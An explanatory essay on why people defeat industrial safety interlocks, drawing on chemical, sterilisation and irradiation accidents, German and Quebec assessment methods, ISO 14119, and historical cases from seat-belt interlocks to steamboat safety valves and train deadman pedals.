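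In February 2004, about 60 days before the explosion, an operator at Illiopolis used the bypass hose without permission, transferred the contents of a working reactor by mistake and caused a release. The company retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion happened 22 days after the deadline.

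In 1992, when Borden owned the plant, a hazard analysis recommended having a supervisor witness every bypass and replacing the bypass hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key, but Borden did neither. In 1999, another team recognised that emptying a working reactor could cause a fire and injuries, but judged the interlock, procedures and training to be sufficient protection.

Haste explains little of what happened. Operations had been normal that evening, and the cleaning was a routine step between batches. The staff cuts described earlier suggest the company was under pressure to save money, but an operator who thought the vessel held cleaning water had no reason to think he was trading safety for time. A pressure reading beside the bottom valve would probably have done more to stop him than a warning not to rush. The failure to redesign the bypass is harder to excuse, but the evidence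 points to an unresolved argument among staff rather than to anyone putting output first.

A later accident shows how hard this kind of mistake is to prevent. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each bottom valve had a chain with two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator held the other. The rules required the control-room operator to hand over the second key in the control room, so that the room would not be left empty. In May 2005, after this handover, the cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, undid the locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The second key did not provide a second check, because the control-room operator never saw which reactor the cleaning operator was about to open.

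### Sterigenics, 2004

Sterigenics sterilised medical products such as syringes in Ontario, California, using ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas. CSB's *Sterigenics* (2006) describes the normal cycle. Workers load the products into a steel chamber, and a computer injects gas until it makes up about 40% of the contents. After a set period, the computer pumps most of the gas out, then washes the chamber several times by letting in nitrogen or air and pumping it out again. Operators open the door a few inches only after these washes. Opening the door also opens a vent that carries the last traces of gas to an oxidiser, which destroys them with an open flame and a catalyst.

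The order of the steps matters because of the flame. Interlocks kept the door from opening too early, and changing the sequence required a manager's password. But the computer tracked pressure, and the plant did not measure how much gas was in the chamber, so people relied on the completed sequence to judge whether the chamber was safe.

Early on 19 August 2004, the system indicated that gas had not entered chamber 7. Operators aborted the cycle and removed the products. Two maintenance technicians ran a small test and then a full calibration cycle with 125 pounds of gas, and found nothing wrong. The CSB described them as "eager to get the chamber back on line". They asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the washes, and he agreed and told one of them the password. That technician entered it, advanced the cycle to the end and opened the door. Gas reached the flame, and the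 fire travelled back along the duct and blew the chamber apart.

Flying glass from the control-room windows injured four people. Three to seven people normally worked near the chambers during a shift, but nobody was there at the time.

The supervisor allowed the shortcut because he and the technicians mistakenly believed that the washes were for removing gas that had soaked into the products. This chamber held no products, so they concluded that the first evacuation had cleared it of gas. Other employees told investigators the same thing, and of the ten people interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew this was wrong. The first evacuation removes about 60% of the gas, so about 50 of the 125 pounds were still inside.

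The backup protection relied on the same sequence. Engineers had designed the ventilation to mix each part of air from the chamber with four parts of much cleaner air before it reached the oxidiser. The CSB estimates that the gas in the chamber was at about 18%. Ideally mixed, it would have reached the flame at:

18% ÷ 5 = 3.6%

Ethylene oxide can explode at a concentration of 2.6%. The dilution was enough to keep the traces left after washing below that level, but not the gas in an unwashed chamber.

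Senior managers had given the supervisor the password because he needed it for maintenance, and they assumed that he knew enough to use it safely. A 1997 training session had covered the fact that the first evacuation left 40% of the gas behind, but he joined the company later, and even that session had not covered empty chambers. The approval rule worked as intended, in that the technicians asked and the supervisor answered, but it added little protection because he shared their mistake.

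The company had also had a warning from an accident at a sister plant in Vernon, near Los Angeles. In November 1997 an operator there confused two chambers and opened one full of gas, which exploded at the oxidiser. Investigators recommended better interlocks and gas monitoring across the company, but Ontario's managers thought the same accident could not happen at their plant because its chambers were automated. Managers at Illiopolis reasoned similarly, treating an interlock as proof that another plant's accident was irrelevant. Ontario's first hazard analysis, in 1993, had listed a door opening with gas inside but gave the consequence as "no effect" because the computer was expected to prevent it.

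The technicians' eagerness is direct evidence of some pressure, since it concerns the bypass itself and the CSB could interview the people involved. The chamber had been out of use for about 12 hours. But the report mentions no deadline or order from management. If the washes had really been pointless, skipping them would have been sensible even without time pressure.

The CSB recommended safeguards such as live measurement of the gas, connected to alarms or interlocks. It also asked the company to train everyone with a password, and to stress that even an empty chamber needs washing. Training corrects this misunderstanding, but measurement would also protect against others that nobody has foreseen.

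### San Salvador, Soreq and Nesvizh

Some plants sterilise goods with gamma rays from cobalt-60, a radioactive metal. The cobalt sits in thin steel rods on a rack, which a hoist lifts from a deep pool of water into a concrete room. Pistons push boxes of products around the rack. When work stops, the hoist releases the rack, and it sinks back into the pool under its own weight. Interlocks are supposed to keep people out of the room until the rack is back in the pool, where the water blocks the radiation.

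In this design, unlike in most factory machines, the same fault can give workers a reason to enter the room and make the room deadly. If boxes jam, the control system is meant to lower the source automatically, but the jammed boxes may hold the rack up. Switching off the power does not help, because cobalt-60 emits radiation for years.

#### San Salvador, 1989

The plant near San Salvador sterilised medical supplies. According to Melara (2019), *Análisis del accidente radiológico de El Salvador*, the accident began at 2 a.m. on 5 February 1989, when the source rack jammed on its way down. The operator bypassed the safety systems and went in with two other workers to free the rack by hand. All three developed acute radiation sickness. Doctors amputated the legs or feet of two of them, and the most heavily exposed worker died six and a half months after the accident. Five days after the first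 event, a second one at the plant exposed four more people.

The safety systems were already in poor condition. *Industrial Irradiators*, a safety poster from the International Atomic Energy Agency, appears to describe the same accident. According to the poster, the door "could be unlocked with a knife" and someone had removed the interlocks that depended on a radiation monitor.

IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in San Salvador* (1990) explains how the plant got into this state. The Canadian supplier had trained three operators when the plant opened, but they left in 1975. After that, training was by word of mouth. El Salvador had no regulations on radiation safety, and civil war kept the supplier's staff away. In 1981, one representative flew in to arrange new cobalt but turned back at the airport. Over 14 years, the plant's staff largely lost their understanding of what the safety systems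 were for.

In an earlier jam, in 1975, boxes blocked the rack and bent it so badly that rods fell out. Nobody received a dose, which shows how much it mattered that the safety systems were then intact and the operators properly trained. The supplier sent people to repair the rack.

Circumstantial evidence points to economic pressure. The IAEA describes a "make do and mend" attitude, which it attributes to the war's effect on the economy. The plant had never renewed its cobalt, which had decayed to about a sixth of its original strength, so goods had to stay near it for much longer. By 1989 each box spent 140 minutes in each of 29 positions, or nearly 68 hours. At that rate, waiting six hours until morning would have delayed only two or three boxes.

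But waiting until morning would not have cleared the jam. The supplier could send a repair team in 1975, but the war made that much less likely in 1989. The workers may have thought they had to either free the rack themselves or shut down for an unknown time. Avoiding such a shutdown is a stronger incentive than avoiding a few late boxes, though this motive is inferred from the plant's circumstances, and the workers are not known to have stated it.

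#### Soreq, 1990

The next accident happened at a similar plant in Israel, a country with fairly good radiation protection, so isolation and war cannot explain it. On 21 June 1990, cartons jammed on the conveyor at Soreq and kept the source raised. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Soreq*, the operator misread two conflicting warning signals, bypassed the safety systems and went in to clear the jam. After about a minute he felt his eyes burning and his head pounding, and left. He died 36 days later.

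One signal was wrong because a small switch on the hoist was slightly out of position. When the source was fully down, a roller on the switch dropped into a notch. When the hoist lifted the source, the roller should have moved out of the notch and changed the signal. Instead, the signal still showed that the source was down. Other safety systems would have given reason to doubt the signal. A technician who knew the equipment could have checked whether it was right by going up to the roof and looking at the roller.

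The operator evidently believed the reassuring signal and took the warning for a malfunction. At Illiopolis, too, a worker thought an interlock was malfunctioning when it was correctly blocking an action. This mistake is easy to make where false trips are common, so when two safety signals disagree, people need a rule to assume the worse one is true until someone has checked.

The plant could also have prevented the jam from trapping the source. After several such jams, including the one at San Salvador in 1975, the supplier sent a notice in 1981 recommending a steel shroud to keep boxes away from the rack. The company at Soreq received the notice, which the regulator had never heard of, but apparently took it as advice and responded by refusing used cartons from customers. The cartons that jammed in 1990 were reportedly new and undamaged. In 1988 the supplier insisted on a shroud, and by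 February 1990 the company had the drawings and planned to fit it later that year.

The only known fact that bears on production pressure is that the conveyor was blocked. A carton normally moved on about every 12 minutes, so an hour's stoppage lost more output than at San Salvador. But the plant had run without the shroud for nine years, and the IAEA calls the reasons unclear.

#### Nesvizh and the requested design changes

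The IAEA was still preparing its report on Soreq when another fatal accident happened in 1991, at Nesvizh in what is now Belarus. Counting earlier deaths in Italy in 1975 and Norway in 1982, this was the fifth fatal accident at an irradiation plant in 17 years. The world had only just over 160 large gamma plants at the time. The IAEA states that people had circumvented safety systems in the Italian and Norwegian cases as well.

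Sometimes the person whose approval is meant to be the safeguard approves the bypass, as happened at Sterigenics. The Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear documentation centre, describes a similar case at a plant with far more cobalt than Soreq. An operator was trying to repair the switch that signals a raised source, and repeated faults caused the interlocks to lock the room. The deputy radiation safety officer authorised the operator to defeat the interlocks, enter through the door where products come out, walk through the irradiation room and open the locked personnel door from inside.

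The IAEA's poster lists the equipment it wants at irradiation plants:

- a door lock and warning lights controlled by a radiation monitor inside the room;
- a fixed monitor with alarms that checks radiation levels independently;
- an interlock that ends irradiation if anyone opens the door;
- monitors where products leave, which stop the conveyor and lower the source if they detect high radiation;
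- an alarm that alerts a second trained person on site if a door opens while the source is exposed.

These five measures would not all have helped equally. Ending irradiation when the door opens requires lowering the source, which a jam can prevent. The monitor that controls the lock is more useful because it responds to radiation rather than to a switch on the hoist. At a plant like Soreq, it would keep the door locked even if the hoist switch indicated that the source was down. If a worker gets in anyway, the alarm to a second person can help, provided that this person knows what to do and is not already helping with the jam. None of the five frees a stuck rack or stops boxes from trapping it. The supplier's shroud addresses that problem, which removes one of the main reasons for going in.

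### Comparing the evidence of production pressure

The table lists the evidence of pressure alongside what the workers seem to have believed. It leaves out Nesvizh because the Soreq report records only that a fatal accident happened there.

| Accident | Evidence of pressure | Apparent belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer | Low stocks, high demand and a shortage of solvent, but no deadline | The unit had made no methomyl |
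| Sterigenics | Technicians "eager" to return the chamber to use | An empty chamber needed no washing |
| San Salvador | A poor plant with little outside help | Unclear, but few people understood the safety systems |
| Soreq | A blocked conveyor | The source was down |
| Formosa | Staff cuts and an inconvenient climb to ask for information | The reactor held only cleaning water |

The evidence of production pressure is most extensive at Bayer, where it comes from stocks, sales, solvent and interviews. Most of it concerns the decision to restart, however, while the bypass began because of a weak heater. Sterigenics has less evidence, but it bears directly on the decision to skip a safety step. The case for pressure at San Salvador rests on the plant's circumstances, and at Soreq on little more than the fact that work had stopped. The case is weakest at Formosa, because the valve positions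 suggest a mix-up.

In at least four of the five cases, the workers seem to have thought that the particular danger was absent. This counts against the idea that people knowingly risk their lives for output. Production pressure may still contribute earlier, by making people less willing to test a convenient belief. With less time pressure, someone at Bayer might have read the laboratory results, and the technicians at Sterigenics might have let the computer finish the washes even though they saw no point in them.

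That explanation is plausible but hard to prove from accidents alone, because people also hold mistaken beliefs when they have plenty of time. A better test would compare how often operators at the same plant bypassed the interlock during start-ups when stocks were high and when they were low. The CSB report on Bayer establishes that some operators were used to bypassing the interlock, but gives no such count.

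## How to remove the reasons for bypassing

The Bayer operators' heater was too weak to satisfy their interlock, so a stronger heater would have helped them, while a stricter rule would not. Many factory interlocks cause similar trouble because the door blocks the operator's view of the cut, the restart takes too long, or the machine offers no way to do a job that needs some movement with the guard open. Engineers can check each task for these problems, preferably before anyone buys the machine.

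### The German assessment of incentives

The best-known method comes from IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, which developed it from the results of the German study. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) presents it as a table that covers one safeguard at a time. Someone who knows how to operate the machine should supply the answers. The steps are:

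1. List every task people do on the machine, including set-up, cleaning and fault-clearing, and the operating mode they use for it.
2. Ask whether the machine allows that task in that mode. If it does not, the incentive is high and there is no need to score it.
3. Ask whether a worker can do the task without bypassing the safeguard. If not, the incentive is again high.
4. Otherwise, imagine that the safeguard is not there and score each benefit to the worker as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear).
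5. Rate the incentive for the task as low if every score is 0, and as "present" if there is at least one + or ++.
6. Give the safeguard the worst rating that any of its tasks received.

The second step exists mainly because of a mode called process observation, which lets someone watch a machine work with few protective measures. The mode is acceptable only under narrow conditions, which only the company's own rules enforce. Using it for any other task counts as a bypass, even if nobody has touched a switch.

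For the fourth step, *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012) lists 11 benefits to consider, including speed, precision, visibility, hearing the process better, less physical effort, less walking and fewer interruptions. Tomei, a Canadian safety engineer, also recommends looking at the total, because several small benefits can add up to a real incentive. IFA's method does not require a total, because a single + is enough to rate the incentive as present.

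The table below shows how an assessment of a lathe door might turn out. All the entries are invented.

| Task and mode | Allowed in this mode? | Possible with the interlock working? | Benefits of a bypass | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making parts, automatic | Yes | Yes | Speed + | Present |
| Testing a new program, automatic | Yes | Yes | Visibility ++ | Present |
| Aligning a tool by eye while the part turns, set-up | Yes | No | Not scored | High |
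| Sweeping out chips, machine stopped | Yes | Yes | None | Low |

The door's overall rating is high because of the alignment task. DGUV rules out averaging the task ratings because an operator who fits a spare actuator to align a tool may leave it there while making parts, and an average would hide that risk.

A machine with a high rating does not meet European safety requirements and should not carry the CE mark. IFA's *A new app* (2018) confirms that a "no" at the second or third step means the machine is unsafe, no matter how the benefits are rated. If the rating is low and people bypass the safeguard anyway, the cause is something other than the machine's design.

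The middle rating, "present", is less informative because it would cover both a door that delays work by two seconds and one that delays it by two minutes. A firm has to go back to the individual scores to decide which to fix first. DGUV also concedes that the method cannot predict whether anyone will bypass the safeguard. That depends partly on how much the obstruction bothers a particular worker and on whether the firm tolerates bypassing.

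DGUV overstates the evidence when it says that the likelihood of bypassing is directly proportional to the benefit. It cites the German study, in which inspectors recorded only machines with a bypass. To establish a proportion, researchers would also need data on machines without one, including machines where bypassing would bring a small benefit and machines where it would bring a large one. It is reasonable to expect more bypassing where the benefit is larger, but nobody has shown that halving the benefit would halve the likelihood of bypassing.

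IFA's *MaSeM*, a free web application, can assess machines with several safeguards and produces a report. The best time to use it is before a purchase, because the buyer may keep the machine for 20 or 30 years and can still decide not to buy it. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the English edition of the survey described earlier, 56% of respondents said their companies took bypassing into account when buying machinery, and 23% said theirs did not.

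More than a fifth of the respondents also knew of cases where a manufacturer's own staff had bypassed a safeguard, most often during installation and test runs. A buyer who sees this should ask which task made the bypass necessary, since the buyer's own operators may soon face the same task.

### What changed in ISO 14119

The 2013 edition of ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocking devices, included IFA's method in an annex. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* explains how it fitted into the designer's work. The designer first applied the basic rules for installing an interlock, then considered whether anyone was likely to want to bypass it. If so, the designer looked for a design change or a different way of working, such as a special operating mode, that would remove or reduce the motive. The designer had to make bypassing harder, for example with coded actuators, only if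 a motive remained.

The 2024 edition keeps an annex on the motivation to defeat interlocks, now Annex G instead of Annex H. The annex is guidance, but the main text has a clause called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", which includes a procedure to follow. ISO's list of the main changes includes new test procedures, material on faults in switches wired in series, and requirements for trapped-key systems, in which a worker needs a key released by one lock to operate another. The assessment of incentives is not on the list.

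Fortress Safety, which sells interlocks, complained that the draft of the new edition focused on making bypasses harder and neglected operators' reasons for wanting them. The list of changes gives this complaint some support, although the clause's title mentions motivation first.

The European version, EN ISO 14119:2025, adopts the 2024 text unchanged and replaces the 2013 edition. According to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*, an amendment of June 2026 made only editorial changes. In August 2026 a legal dispute over free access to standards was still keeping the new edition out of the EU's Official Journal. Until it appears there, designers can use its method, but following it does not give a manufacturer the legal presumption that the machine meets the matching requirements of EU law.

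### The Quebec tool

IFA's method concentrates on what a worker gains from the machine itself. For her thesis, Haghighi searched the literature for other reasons as well and collected 72 possible incentives, which she sorted into five groups: ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour, and corporate climate. They include guards that hide the tool, inexperienced operators, and managers who tolerate bypassing. She also collected 82 remedies, which she classed as technical, organisational or individual. The most common in the literature were better design, consulting employees before buying a machine, supervision, training and regular inspections.

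Haghighi and her supervisors then built the tool that practitioners tried in four Quebec plants. The user lists the activities on a machine and their operating modes, and records whether workers bypass each safeguard. The user also marks which of the 72 incentives apply and whether their effect is slight or significant. The tool uses these answers to rate the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high.

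These levels depend heavily on whether workers are already bypassing the safeguard. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports that every safeguard workers were bypassing was rated significant or high, while every safeguard they could bypass but had not was rated moderate, however many incentives there were. One light curtain, a set of beams that stops a machine when someone interrupts them, was rated moderate despite 40 incentives to bypass it during maintenance of a press. A fixed guard on a coating machine had only two incentives but was rated significant because workers were already bypassing it.

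This is a sensible way to set priorities, since an existing bypass is more urgent than a possible future one. But the user enters information about existing bypassing at the start, so the tool's agreement with the bypassing in these plants is not evidence that it can predict bypassing. A plant that wants to prevent new bypasses should also look at the incentives behind its moderate ratings.

Productivity incentives came up most often, which fits the idea that production pressure drives bypassing, but the evidence is weak. The practitioners were safety specialists who did not operate the machines, and the researchers concede that the practitioners' answers would be more objective if operators took part. One plant supplied 15 of the 37 activities and many of the longest lists of incentives, so it strongly influenced the totals. The result also depends on how the 72 incentives are divided into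 groups, because users have more chances to mark an incentive in a larger group.

The five practitioners gave the tool an average satisfaction score of 82%, based on six yes-or-no questions. Their companies had volunteered, and a member of the research team guided them through the assessment. This suggests that specialists can use the tool and find it helpful, though one company found it a poor fit for machines it was building for customers. It doesn't show that the tool reduces bypassing. To test that, researchers would have to count bypasses before and after a plant acted on the results, and compare them with those at a similar plant that had not used the tool. They could also check whether two people assessing the same machine separately give it the same rating.

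### Remedies and the incentives they remove

Special operating modes remove the strongest incentive to bypass an interlock, which is that a task is impossible with the guard shut. In DGUV's survey, 63% of respondents named fault-finding and fault-clearing among the tasks for which people most often bypassed safeguards, 52% named set-up and 51% named repair. All three often require someone to watch the machine move. If it moves only with the guard shut, a worker who has to see or reach inside must either give up the task or bypass the interlock.

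Otto's *Checklist* (2019) sets three conditions for setting up a running machine with a guard open. Automatic control must be off. The machine must run at reduced speed or power where possible. The worker must use an enabling device, a switch that allows movement only while the worker holds it, and move the machine in small steps with a button or an electronic handwheel. A hold-to-run control similarly stops the machine when the worker lets go.

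Reduced speed gives people more time to react, and holding a control keeps at least one hand away from the tool. These measures protect a nearby colleague less, because the colleague depends on the person at the control letting go in time. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, therefore reserves such set-up work for trained staff.

The mode also has to suit the task. The Quebec researchers mention a quarter of full speed as an example, but a mode that slow won't help anyone find a fault that appears only at half speed. On cleaning, DGUV notes that many manuals tell people to clean a machine at a standstill, but workers often clean it while it is running because this is faster or more thorough. A mode that moves the machine a little at a time with the guard open can give them most of that benefit safely.

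KANBrief (2012) adds that the safety standard for a particular type of machine may lack a necessary mode, in which case the standard needs to change too.

#### Visibility

Better visibility removes the incentive to open a door just to see the cut, which was among the most common incentives in the Quebec plants. British operators complained that metal chips soon marked the clear panels, so a bigger window would not have helped them for long. Procter recommends panels that resist scratches or are easy to replace, better lighting, and cameras protected from chips and cutting fluid. DGUV suggests deflectors or extraction to keep chips and fluid out of the operator's line of sight. Otto also lists peepholes and mirrors, which cost much less than a camera.

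#### Restarting

A bypass saves less time if the machine restarts quickly. Much of the delay may come after the door closes again. Some machines lose their reference point, the position from which they measure every movement, if someone opens the guard at the wrong moment. For these machines, DGUV recommends a guard lock, which can keep the door shut until a suitable point in the cycle. Designers should also check whether a half-finished part is still usable after an interruption. If opening the door ruins an expensive part, the operator has a strong reason to keep the machine running even if the restart is fast.

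Controls outside the guard can let the operator make small adjustments without opening the door. Where people have to reach in often, a light curtain may suit the job better than a door, because there is nothing to open and close. On a large machine, the designer may be able to have the interlock stop only the section that someone is entering.

#### False trips

Reducing false trips removes a reason to silence a safeguard. It also makes workers less likely to dismiss a correct warning or block, as workers apparently did at Illiopolis and Soreq. Maintenance staff can prevent some false trips by realigning a switch, replacing a worn part or protecting a sensor from dirt. DGUV advises designing safeguards to need little more than the machine's annual maintenance.

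False trips are one of Haghighi's 72 incentives, but the Quebec practitioners did not mark them for any of the 37 activities. False trips may have been rare in those plants, so a firm should check its own stoppage records before it spends money on this remedy.

#### Equipment that can meet the condition

An interlock is useless if the equipment cannot satisfy it in normal work. Bayer's heater is the clearest example, but the same thing happens with guards. Some British operators had workpieces too large or awkward to fit behind the supplied guard, so it could not close and the interlock kept the machine from running. The remedy may be a larger enclosure, a different machine, or declining the job. Buyers can avoid the problem by specifying their largest workpiece before they order.

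#### Incentives that redesign leaves in place

When DGUV's survey asked which measures helped most to prevent bypassing, 72% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery or controls that detect a bypass. A clear commitment from management came next, with 67%. Only 42% chose safeguards that were easier to use, and 29% chose machines that needed less maintenance.

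Operators might have ranked the measures differently, but the respondents have a point about management. Redesigning a door doesn't help much if the production target is still based on running with the interlock bypassed, and only management can change the target. However, a supervisor's commitment may have less effect on a night shift when the supervisor is at home, while a faster door saves the same time on every shift.

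### An illustrative lathe

The following example uses invented figures. An operator opens a lathe door 30 times in a shift of 450 working minutes, once for each part. Each time, the interlock adds 40 seconds, made up of 15 seconds for the spindle to stop, 5 for the door to unlock and 20 to restart. The loss per shift is:

30 × 40 seconds = 1,200 seconds = 20 minutes

This is about 4.4% of the shift. The company then fits a better brake and a quicker lock, and changes the control program so that the machine resumes without repeating its whole start-up routine. The three delays fall to 3, 1 and 4 seconds, or 8 seconds in total:

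30 × 8 seconds = 240 seconds = 4 minutes

The redesign cut the maximum time a bypass could save from 20 minutes a shift to 4, so there is much less incentive to use one. The door still protects the operator.

With the original interlock, each part takes 15 minutes, including 40 seconds for the interlock, so an operator can finish 30 parts in a shift. Without any interlock delay, each part would take 14 minutes 20 seconds, and the operator could finish 31.4. The redesigned door brings the time to 14 minutes 28 seconds, or 31.1 parts per shift. An operator on piece rates could finish one more part per shift by bypassing the old interlock. With the new door, the operator gets that extra part without a bypass, and bypassing would gain only about one further part every three or four shifts.

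The company gains 16 minutes of machine time per shift, or nearly 59 hours a year over 220 shifts. If an hour of machine time is worth €60, the redesign brings in about €3,500 a year, not counting any injuries it prevents. The safety specialist can show this figure to the finance department.

In IFA's table, however, the score for speed might fall from ++ to +, and the rating would still be "present". A firm that looked only at ratings would miss most of the improvement, so it should also record the seconds. It should watch what operators do afterwards too, because the redesign doesn't fix any problem with visibility or set-up.

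### The 1974 seat-belt interlock

American drivers who disliked an interlock got rid of it through legislation, whereas factory workers can usually only work around theirs. In the early 1970s most Americans did not wear seat belts, and regulators wanted cars to protect occupants automatically, for example with airbags. As an interim alternative, they allowed carmakers to fit an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Most new cars of the 1974 model year had one.

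The interlock applied to every start, including moving the car a few metres up a driveway. A sensor in the passenger seat responded to weight, so a bag of groceries or a dog could also keep the car from starting. This was a false trip, since there was no passenger to protect. Many owners disconnected the system, and many complained to Congress. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that barred the regulator from requiring such an interlock, or a warning buzzer lasting more than eight seconds.

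People in cars with the interlock wore their belts more often than before, so it was working to some extent when Congress ended it. Public anger removed the requirement from every future car, whereas a bypass in a factory usually disables the protection on one machine. The ban covered all seat-belt interlocks, not just the faulty sensing, so engineers lost the chance to improve the design under the same rule.

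Asking IFA's questions would have revealed part of the problem. A driver with groceries on the seat had to move them or buckle them in before the car would start normally, which is hard to justify as protection. A better sensor could have solved this, and the system could have allowed very slow driving without a belt. The inconvenience made the interlock easier to attack, but no redesign would have satisfied drivers who objected, on grounds of personal freedom, to the government forcing them to wear a belt.

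### Will people use special modes for production?

One objection to special operating modes is that they give workers an official way to run a machine with the guard open. A mode meant for ten minutes of set-up could become the normal way to make parts. DGUV requires manufacturers to make such misuse difficult or impossible, but its guide includes no figures on how often it happens.

The objection is weak for a mode that is slow and needs a hand on the control, because the features that make it safer also make it useless for production. If the 14 minutes 20 seconds of work on each part in the lathe example is all cutting, it would take over 57 minutes at a quarter of the speed, and the operator would have to hold a switch throughout. Nobody under pressure to produce would choose this over closing the door, which takes 8 seconds.

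Process observation mode, by contrast, lets someone watch the real process, so it may run at or near production speed, and only company rules keep it within its limits. The objection is strong here. A firm should first ask whether a window or camera would be enough. If it still needs the mode, it can restrict the mode switch to people with a specific task, have the control system return to automatic operation, with the guard closed, after a set time, and log how long the mode is in use. Six hours of process observation on a machine that needed 20 minutes would be a clear sign of misuse.

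Without a special mode, people whose task requires movement with the guard open are likely to bypass the interlock, as DGUV expects. They then work at whatever speed the machine allows, without an enabling device, and may leave the bypass in place afterwards. A special mode may be safer even if people sometimes misuse it, provided that it keeps its speed limit and hold-to-run control.

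## How to make an interlock harder to bypass

Better design rarely removes every reason to bypass an interlock, so engineers also try to make bypassing it difficult. They have done this since the age of steam, usually after learning how people got around the previous design, and workers often then found a way around the new one.

### Safety valves on steam boilers

A safety valve lets steam out of a boiler before the pressure can burst it. On many early boilers, a weight on a lever held the valve shut. Suppose a valve has an area of 10 square inches and sits 3 inches from the lever's pivot, and a 50-pound weight hangs 30 inches from the pivot. The lever multiplies the weight by ten, so the valve opens at 50 pounds per square inch. If someone slides the weight out to 36 inches, the valve opens at 60. A crew could get more power from the engine by moving the weight out, adding another or tying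 the lever down, because each let the pressure rise higher.

American riverboats competed on speed. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle*, a famously fast steamboat, exploded near Cincinnati, killing 81 people. In *Blood and Steam*, White (2019) recounts that a rival had nearly matched the *Moselle*'s speed and the captain wanted to protect the boat's reputation. White relies on an 1856 directory of disasters that he considers slightly sensationalised. The story suggests pressure to go fast but doesn't establish that anyone had tampered with a valve.

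#### The laws of 1838 and 1852

Less than three months later, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It required a boiler inspection every six months and made crews open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, when the engine uses no steam but the fire keeps burning and the pressure climbs. But the Act didn't address weighting a valve while the boat was moving, and the crew could still reach every valve. A crew member whose misconduct killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, but people who expected no explosion had little reason to fear that penalty.

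Seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the next major law, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. This time the U.S. Congress addressed tampering directly. Inspectors set a maximum pressure for each boiler. If they thought it necessary, they could take one safety valve "wholly from the control" of everyone navigating the boat, and their certificate had to record how they secured it. Anyone who deliberately loaded or obstructed a valve, "whether acting under orders or not", faced a $200 penalty and up to 18 months in prison.

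If one valve was out of the crew's reach, steam would still escape when they tied down the others, provided the protected valve could release steam as fast as the boiler made it. The law let inspectors decide whether to require such a valve, so its text doesn't show how many boats had one.

The act also required pieces of alloy that melted and let steam out when the boiler reached the temperature matching its permitted pressure. Hanging a weight on a lever did not stop them from melting. The Treasury Department promoted the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which used the same kind of alloy to warn of an unsafe boiler without relying on the engineer's attention. By 1855 the department had installed it on hundreds of steamboats.

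According to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008), officials regarded the guard as insurance against incompetent engineers. The engineers thought it robbed them of control over their own machinery, and called it a "humbug". Their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s, much as the people constrained by the seat-belt interlock got rid of it. The guard apparently didn't work well either, so it is hard to know whether the engineers would have accepted a reliable one.

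#### Locks and keys

Another safeguard was a locked box over the valve. In February 1858 a magistrate in Hull, England, fined the engineer of the steam vessel *James Watt* for weighting its valve. The engineer had taken the key to the valve box from the sleeping master's pocket while they were towing a ship to Sunderland with the wind blowing towards the shore. He told the master on the way home, but the master left the extra weight in place after they reached Hull, and the magistrate fined him too.

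Inspections could also miss a temporary bypass. A report preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes describes an explosion on a tug. To raise the pressure, the tug's engineer had shifted the valve's weight and tied a rope to the escape pipe. The rope had not been there when the inspector came.

*On The Prevention Of Accidents From Explosion* describes a steam packet company whose engineers could lift a valve to relieve the boiler's pressure but could not load it beyond the set pressure. Letting them relieve the pressure in an emergency removed one good excuse for interfering with the valve.

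#### Ramsbottom's locomotive valve

A hanging weight would bounce on a moving locomotive, so builders used a spring balance at the end of a long lever, and the crew could tighten it with a nut. The balance was also inaccurate, because the lever strained the spring further as the valve rose. The treatise *The steam engine* says the pressure could exceed the balance's reading by up to 10 pounds per square inch. The Science Museum's *Safety valve* notes that crews sometimes adjusted their valves to get more power.

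John Ramsbottom, a British railway engineer, described a replacement in *On an Improved Safety Valve* (1856). Two short pillars stand on the boiler with a valve on top of each. A bar rests across both valves, and one strong spring midway between them pulls it down. Nuts set the spring's tension, but a shoulder on the fitting stops anyone from tightening them past the maximum load. One end of the bar extends past its valve to form a handle, which the crew can use to check that the valves move freely.

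The handle looks like an invitation to tamper, but forcing it either way makes one of the valves open early. In Ramsbottom's example, each valve is 3 inches across and opens at 80 pounds per square inch. Its area is about 7.07 square inches, so the spring holds it down with about 566 pounds. Assume that the handle extends past the nearer valve by the same distance as the valves are apart. If someone hangs 50 pounds on it, the bar pivots on the nearer valve and takes 50 pounds off the farther one, which then opens at:

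(566 − 50) ÷ 7.07 ≈ 73 pounds per square inch

Pushing the handle up with the same force takes 100 pounds off the nearer valve, which then opens at about 66.

A crew could still hang a weight from the middle of the bar, where it would load both valves equally. Raising the limit by 10 pounds per square inch would take a weight of about 141 pounds, which a supervisor would probably notice. Ramsbottom claimed only that the valves "cannot be easily tampered with", and this seems right.

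*The Locomotive Of Today* calls Ramsbottom's valve the most common safety valve on British locomotives. Its popularity does not show that tampering fell. The valve also opened about three times as far as the old type for the same excess pressure, so railways had a good reason to buy it besides its resistance to tampering. *The Locomotive Of Today* also describes metal collars placed under the fixings of safety valves, which let the crew slacken a valve but made it almost impossible to overload one without leaving obvious signs.

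### Pedals that stop a train

A driver who collapses can't brake, so many trains have a deadman's pedal or handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. This control fails if something other than an alert driver can hold it.

#### Hinton, 1986

On 8 February 1986 a freight train ran past stop signals near Hinton, Alberta, and hit a passenger train, killing 23 people. The *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) found that the freight train would have stopped if its pedal had been working properly and the driver's foot had come off it in time.

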